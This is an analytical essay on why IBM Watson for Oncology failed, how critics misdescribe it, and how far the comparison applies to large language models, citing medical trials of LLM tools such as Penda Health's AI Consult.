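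### Whether Watson was AI snake oil

The phrase "AI snake oil" is now closely linked to the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan told Princeton Engineering that it means AI that doesn't work as advertised and probably can't. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) doesn't name Watson in any heading of its chapter on why myths persist, and their preview, *A sneak peek into the book*, doesn't name it either. The preview calls AI for health care "failure after failure", but in a passage about Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years.

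Narayanan and Kapoor attribute hype to several groups. Researchers have reasons to exaggerate and often publish too little detail for others to check their results. Companies don't have to publish any evidence, and buyers and investors seldom examine their claims carefully. Newsrooms with shrinking budgets rewrite press releases, and readers tend to treat software as if it had human qualities. Narayanan and Kapoor also devote part of their last chapter to why people want snake oil. Narayanan told Hendrix (2024), in an interview also titled *AI Snake Oil*, that broken AI often appeals to broken institutions, such as hiring departments with far too many applications to read.

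Much of this could describe Watson's reception, especially the uncritical press and the customers who didn't know how it worked. But their main target is predictive AI, a different kind of product that forecasts things like whether a defendant will commit another crime. In an excerpt from the book, they say it often doesn't work at all. Watson for Oncology is closer to the content moderation software discussed in their preview, which can learn a standard that people have set but can't decide what the standard should be. The New York doctors set the standard for Watson.

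The stricter half of Narayanan's definition, that a product can't work as advertised, is also hard to apply. Watson for Oncology didn't work as advertised, but that doesn't show that it couldn't. In the blind comparison in Bangkok, specialists found Watson's choice acceptable most of the time, although they rejected it more often than the doctors' choice.

### Mistakes in the retellings

Critics often treat the two cancer projects as one. Raji and colleagues write that MD Anderson cancelled its Watson contracts "at Memorial-Sloan Kettering" after spending $62 million. MD Anderson spent that money on a separate system in Houston. This looks like a slip, since they distinguish the projects a few pages earlier in the same paper. Still, a reader could conclude that the Memorial Sloan Kettering product cost one hospital $62 million and never reached a patient, when hospitals in several countries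 were using it.

Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy skepticism in AI*, say that Watson for Oncology failed because of "inaccurate, unsafe, and biased recommendations". They refer readers to Schmidt's article about MD Anderson, whose doctors never used their system on patients. STAT's documents would support the word "unsafe", but they don't show that IBM withdrew the product because of bad advice. Marai and colleagues also repeat IBM's advertising while criticizing it, writing that IBM designed the product to analyze vast amounts of medical data. Raji and colleagues use the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism like this, which takes a company's claims at face value.

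Other writers describe Watson as a tool for diagnosing cancer. Marcus's podcast describes it as a system that "was meant to diagnose" the disease, and Raji and colleagues write of IBM's attempt to support cancer diagnoses. Watson for Oncology instead recommended treatments for patients who already had a diagnosis. This matters because a laboratory can often confirm a diagnosis, while good doctors may disagree about treatment. Calling Watson a diagnostic tool makes its failure sound like simple inaccuracy and hides the harder problem of deciding what counts as a correct answer.

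Accurate numbers can also mislead. In *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, Lobentanzer (2026) contrasts IBM's figure of up to 96 percent agreement between Watson and doctors with the 48.9 percent found in a later Korean study. But IBM's figure is for lung cancer and the Korean figure is for colon cancer. The Korean figure also leaves out treatments that Watson listed "for consideration", and including them raises it to 65.8 percent. Lobentanzer mentions the definitions of agreement and the differences between countries but still concludes that outside testing failed to reproduce IBM's results.

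His other medical example is much clearer. The health software company Epic reported that its sepsis model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a standard measure of how well it separated patients with sepsis from those without. Outside researchers used the same measure on 38,455 hospital stays and got 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

### Too many causes for one lesson

Watson's failure is hard to reduce to a single lesson because messy records, poor management, narrow training, high running costs and exaggerated marketing may all have contributed. Any one of these might have been enough to make a product fail, and nobody repeated either project with just one of them changed to see which mattered.

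Writers tend to attribute Watson's troubles to causes that match their own interests. A columnist for the trade magazine KMWorld blamed execution and noted that financial analysts had worried about data and service costs since 2016. In a case study for business students published by INSEAD (2023), Timo Vuori describes a company that kept increasing its commitment after good laboratory results, until managers expected things they couldn't deliver. IBM maintained that the MD Anderson system could have gone into use if the hospital had continued the project.

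*From Replacement to Orchestration* (2026), which proposes a framework for using AI agents in corporate research, attributes Watson's difficulties partly to a lack of "bounded autonomy mechanisms", but Watson for Oncology had hardly any autonomy to limit. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) instead uses Watson's work on cancer as an example of a machine making suggestions while people keep the final authority.

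Hospitals that bought Watson for Oncology could have staff type in patients' details, and they had nothing to do with MD Anderson's purchasing. The product still gave some dangerous advice and often disagreed with local doctors, so neither unreadable records nor MD Anderson's mismanagement can fully explain Watson's problems in cancer care. Raji and Dobbe add that IBM's genomics project was the most successful Watson launch, and suggest that this was because genetic data are structured and consistently recorded. If so, data quality mattered a great deal. But the genomics project also had a different task, which may have been easier.

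Detailed case reviews might have shown whether a bad Watson recommendation came from its training or from a mistake in entering the case. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals hold such reviews for AI failures, much as surgeons do for deaths and complications, and follow each failure from the patient's data through the software's output and the doctor's interpretation to the final result.

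The critics' best reply is that they don't need to know which cause was decisive. Raji and colleagues observe that misleading claims often occur alongside other failures, so they would expect a mixture of causes. They demand that companies show their products work, whether the underlying problem is data, training or management. Similarly, under American consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading claim without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. A proper trial of Watson for Oncology would have protected hospitals because it could have shown that the product didn't help patients, even before anyone knew why.

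This reply works for critics who want better evidence and more honest marketing, but not for those who use Watson to argue that AI can't do a doctor's work. Their argument holds only if the limits of the technology were the decisive cause of Watson's failure.

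## Whether the Watson comparison fits large language models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, ten months after IBM agreed to sell much of Watson Health. By the following spring, writers were asking whether ChatGPT would disappoint as Watson had. They didn't all expect the same problems, and large language models differ from Watson much more in some respects than in others.

### How writers compare Watson with LLMs

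In *America Forgot About IBM Watson. Is ChatGPT Next?* (*The Atlantic*, May 2023), Schwerin argued that IBM reduced Watson to business tools after its quiz win and that ChatGPT was on the same path. This is a prediction that the technology will become dull, not that it will fail. According to a summary on the eMarketer podcast *The Daily* (Bourne and Sevilla, 2023), Schwerin noted that more than 100 million people were using Watson tools for jobs such as customer service.

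Mik (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, makes a harsher comparison about legal work. Mik writes that people once expected Watson to revolutionize the legal profession, but it "turned out to be a complete failure", and that they now expect the same of LLMs. The sources cited for this are Strickland's article on health care, Lohr's retrospective and an essay by Marcus on deep learning, which together are thin support for a claim about law. But Mik's main argument doesn't depend on Watson. LLMs learn to predict words, so in Mik's view they can't understand text or tell fact from fiction, and their fluent writing tempts lawyers to trust them.

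In Aventine's transcript of his 2023 podcast, which doesn't mention ChatGPT by name, Marcus says IBM's biggest mistake was to think that one size fits all in AI. He also worries that promises from big companies are crowding out academic research, as IBM's promises about Watson once did. The Harvard researcher Isaac Kohane recalls that when he described his work to students and other professors, they would tell him Watson was already solving the problem.

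Two of the harshest critics of medical AI make objections that don't depend on Watson. The linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, spent most of *A Bad Case of Hype-itis*, a February 2026 episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, on medical AI and never mentioned Watson. They object that nobody is accountable for a chatbot's advice in the way a doctor is, that AI companies design many of the medical benchmarks themselves, and that a company can change its product after someone has tested it.

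Others rejected the comparison from the start. *Why ChatGPT won't crash and burn like IBM Watson* (2023), from the Swiss business school IMD, praised Microsoft for trying ChatGPT first in internet search, where the risks were fairly low, while IBM had gone into hospitals. Martin Kohn, formerly of IBM Research, had advised IBM to start with tasks Watson would definitely be good at, such as predicting a bad reaction to a drug, but executives wanted to "go big". That contrast no longer held after January 2026, when OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records to the chatbot.

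### Custom systems and general models

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, described Watson as "Right technology, wrong go-to-market approach" in The Verge's *Why IBM CEO Arvind Krishna is still hiring humans* in December 2025. He said that IBM had picked one of the toughest fields in health care, which he called "inappropriate", and had sold Watson as a single block when engineers wanted parts they could open up, adjust and build into their own applications.

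The second half of that verdict is more convincing than the first. Krishna said Watson contained "literally the same technologies" as LLMs, because it used machine learning and statistics. But DeepQA worked quite differently from an LLM, and Krishna himself explained what the newer models changed. Before LLMs, he said, a company had to pay people to label large amounts of data for a single task, and pay them again when the data or the task changed. LLMs learn from huge amounts of unlabeled text, and a company can adapt one model to many tasks. He estimated that half a dozen people with plenty of computing power can now do what once took 30 or 40 PhDs and 40 or 50 engineers six months.

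Krishna sells LLM software under the name watsonx, so he has a reason to exaggerate how bad the old approach was and how cheap the new one is. Still, his explanation fits what happened with Watson for Oncology, which doctors had to train one cancer at a time and retrain as treatments changed. Another IBM executive, Tarun Chopra, told The Drum (2023) that the company had learned it couldn't offer everybody a bespoke AI system. Watson's price had also made it hard for companies to use, according to a Reuters report excerpted in Slashdot's *IBM Unveils New Watsonx, AI and Data Platform*.

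AI Consult, a tool built by Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, shows how much has changed. It checks the work of clinical officers, who have three years of medical training plus an internship and see most of Penda's patients. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe the tool in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. When an officer finishes an important part of a patient's record, the software sends the notes to an LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The officer has to read a red warning before going on.

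This looks a lot like Watson for Oncology, including the colors, but nobody at Penda had to train the model. The developers wrote instructions that included summaries of clinical guidelines and a few examples of each color, and they can switch to a different model. The software also reads ordinary typed notes. Marcus had said in his podcast that AI wasn't yet good enough to read patients' notes and interpret them correctly.

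Penda still had to do a great deal of custom work. Officers had to press a button to open the first version. They used it in only about 60 percent of visits and often ignored correct advice. The developers then made it run automatically, but had to work out when. If it ran only after the patient left for the pharmacy, the officer had usually explained the treatment already and found it awkward to take back. People learned to ignore red warnings when there were too many. The system also slowed down badly when many officers used it at once, so the developers had to rewrite part of it.

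In the first month, officers who saw the warnings left only slightly fewer serious problems uncorrected than colleagues who didn't. The number fell substantially after managers coached the officers and showed them how they compared with their peers. The comparison with Watson therefore holds for the work of fitting a system into a clinic, but it mostly fails for model building, because LLMs have removed most of the work of building a separate model for each use.

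### What followed GPT-3

When Mitchell wrote about the first-step fallacy in 2021, she listed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, beside Watson as something people had hailed as a step toward general intelligence. IBM has since kept Watson's name but, as Krishna put it, rebuilt the technology underneath, whereas OpenAI kept developing language models. In May 2026 one of OpenAI's models disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

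GPT-3 was therefore a step toward much more capable systems, and Watson is a poor guide to what happens after an impressive early language model. Mitchell's general warning could still be right, since a success in mathematics doesn't prove that the same path leads to general intelligence. But it was a mistake to treat the two systems as the same kind of case, because only GPT-3 could already take on many tasks without being rebuilt.

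*Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, also distinguishes Watson from large language models. It places Watson in a long history of AI that impressed people in the lab and disappointed them in practice, and contrasts this with the neural networks of the 2010s, which kept exceeding expectations. The columnist still criticizes LLMs, calling them "engines of bullshit". One piece of evidence is a test based on the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show in which the contestant does better by switching doors. The columnist wrote six variants in which switching wouldn't help, and ChatGPT recommended switching in every one, once advising the contestant to choose an open door with a goat behind it.

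That was good evidence that ChatGPT at the time was repeating a familiar answer. Repetition can't explain the Erdős result, because nobody had written down a disproof for a model to repeat. The result also counts against Mik's claim that systems trained to predict words will remain unable to do complex reasoning.

Mik's point about checking answers is stronger. Mathematicians can establish that a proof is correct, but many legal questions have several defensible answers, and a lawyer who doesn't know the subject may not notice a bad one. IBM had the same difficulty when it moved Watson from quiz clues to cancer treatment. A model's skill at mathematics is therefore weak evidence of the quality of its legal advice.

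### Users, revenue and losses

More than a billion people now use AI. In its announcement of ChatGPT Health, which Bender and Hanna read out on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, OpenAI said that 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. IBM's cancer product never reached nearly as many people. In a 2018 clip played by Aventine, Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, told Fox Business that the total number of patients would pass 100,000.

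User counts can mislead, though, as Schwerin's figure of 100 million for Watson shows. A customer who reaches an automated help line may count as a user of the software behind it without having chosen it or knowing its name. Bourne and Sevilla replied to Schwerin that most people had only watched Watson on television, while anyone could try ChatGPT. Bourne thought ChatGPT might become obsolete but that nobody would forget it. Direct use also lets people look for a product's faults, a chance that hospital executives who bought Watson on IBM's word did not have.

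Revenue is better evidence that customers want something. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). It still had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, after an operating profit the quarter before. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. The company has also committed to about $895 billion in future spending.

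So the demand is real, but it may not cover the cost. Krishna told The Verge that he doesn't think AI is a bubble, though he expects that some of the borrowed money will never be repaid and that only two or three of every ten competitors will win. If he is right, some companies could fail as badly as Watson Health did while the technology remains in use. Individual uses can be very cheap. In a later trial of AI Consult, the LLM cost an average of 4 cents per patient.

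### Medical tests and medical use

Watson was much better at *Jeopardy!* than at anything IBM sold it for afterwards. LLMs have a similar gap in medicine, and researchers have measured it more carefully than they did for Watson.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized study led from Oxford. The researchers gave 1,298 adults descriptions of common medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a family doctor or going to an emergency room. Some participants were given one of three LLMs to help them (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest could use whatever they normally would.

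When the researchers gave the situations directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2 percent of the time. They did no better than people who did not use the models.

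In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji blames both the participants and the models. Participants left out important details or misread the replies, and the models sometimes gave too much weight to a single word or answered differently when symptoms were similar. The participants lacked the training doctors get in drawing a clear account out of a patient. Watson didn't have this problem on *Jeopardy!* because the clues were complete.

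The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But Ranji also describes a 2026 study in which Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the newly released ChatGPT Health. In over half of the emergencies, it advised care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediate care. Its advice was more accurate when the case included vital signs or lab results.

A trained clinician can supply that information, so AI Consult is a fairer test of what LLMs can add to ordinary care. The first study of the tool covered 39,849 visits to 15 of Penda's clinics. Half the officers in each clinic, chosen at random, had AI Consult. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used it. Korom and colleagues report 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every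 18 visits.

OpenAI paid for this study, helped analyze the results and picked the doctors on the panel. The doctors saw only the written records, so a tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes could make care look better than it was. When Penda called patients afterwards, 3.8 percent of those in the AI group and 4.3 percent of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

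Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients did better with AI Consult. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0 percent).

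Some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other, so the raw rates aren't the best comparison. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI. But the plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more, so the trial didn't show that AI reduced failures. Officers with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, and the researchers found no sign that it harmed anyone.

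One of the trial's partners announced the result under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (NIHR Birmingham BRC, 2026). The headline is accurate, but the main finding, that short-term patient outcomes didn't change significantly, appears only in the text of the announcement.

Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, which makes a small benefit hard to detect, and some larger benefits take more than two weeks to appear. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer named Njeri says AI Consult helped her catch a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Finding the defect could matter enormously to that child without changing the 14-day failure rate. But this is one case, and the trial is much better evidence about the average patient.

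Unlike Watson for Oncology, AI Consult had a randomized trial within months of its launch, and the researchers published the disappointing result. As with Watson, good answers from LLMs have not reliably led to better health, but doctors and patients now have a much better idea of where good answers fail to improve it.

### Fast progress and slow effects

Programming has a similar gap, even though it is one of the things LLMs do best. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. A 30 percent increase in releases is still large, and far more than anyone showed for Watson in medicine, but someone who looked only at the amount of code would expect a much larger one.

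Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer a way to make sense of such results in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Two of them wrote *AI Snake Oil*, but they now call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They argue that the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organizations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones.

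This keeps the most useful part of the Watson comparison and drops the prediction that the technology will disappoint. Its weak point is that at least some organizations seem to be changing quickly, judging by Anthropic's growth, and new companies can build their work around AI from the beginning. However, that growth reflects spending on AI, and the coding study suggests that the benefits lag behind the spending.

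Watson is poor evidence for the three researchers' position, because its advice was often bad and hospitals had good reason not to follow it. AI Consult is better evidence. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 of its red warnings, and they judged 92 percent safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The officers followed the advice fully in only about a fifth of these cases and ignored it in almost a quarter.
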